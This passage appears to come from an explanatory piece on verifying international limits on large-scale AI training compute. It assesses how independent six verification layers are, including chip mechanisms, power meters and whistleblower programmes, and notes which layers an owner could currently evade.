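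If each of the six layers independently missed half of all violations, one violation in 64 would escape them all. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which is probably fair for a chip and a power meter. The three layers that rely on people are less independent, because a state security service could both threaten whistleblowers and coach the staff whom inspectors interview.

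Baker and colleagues base their analysis on published work and 18 expert interviews, and cover only computation that uses thousands of chips for months. They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with little preparation. An owner could probably get around the chip and sensor layers until research advances on problems such as checking that a finished chip matches its published design.
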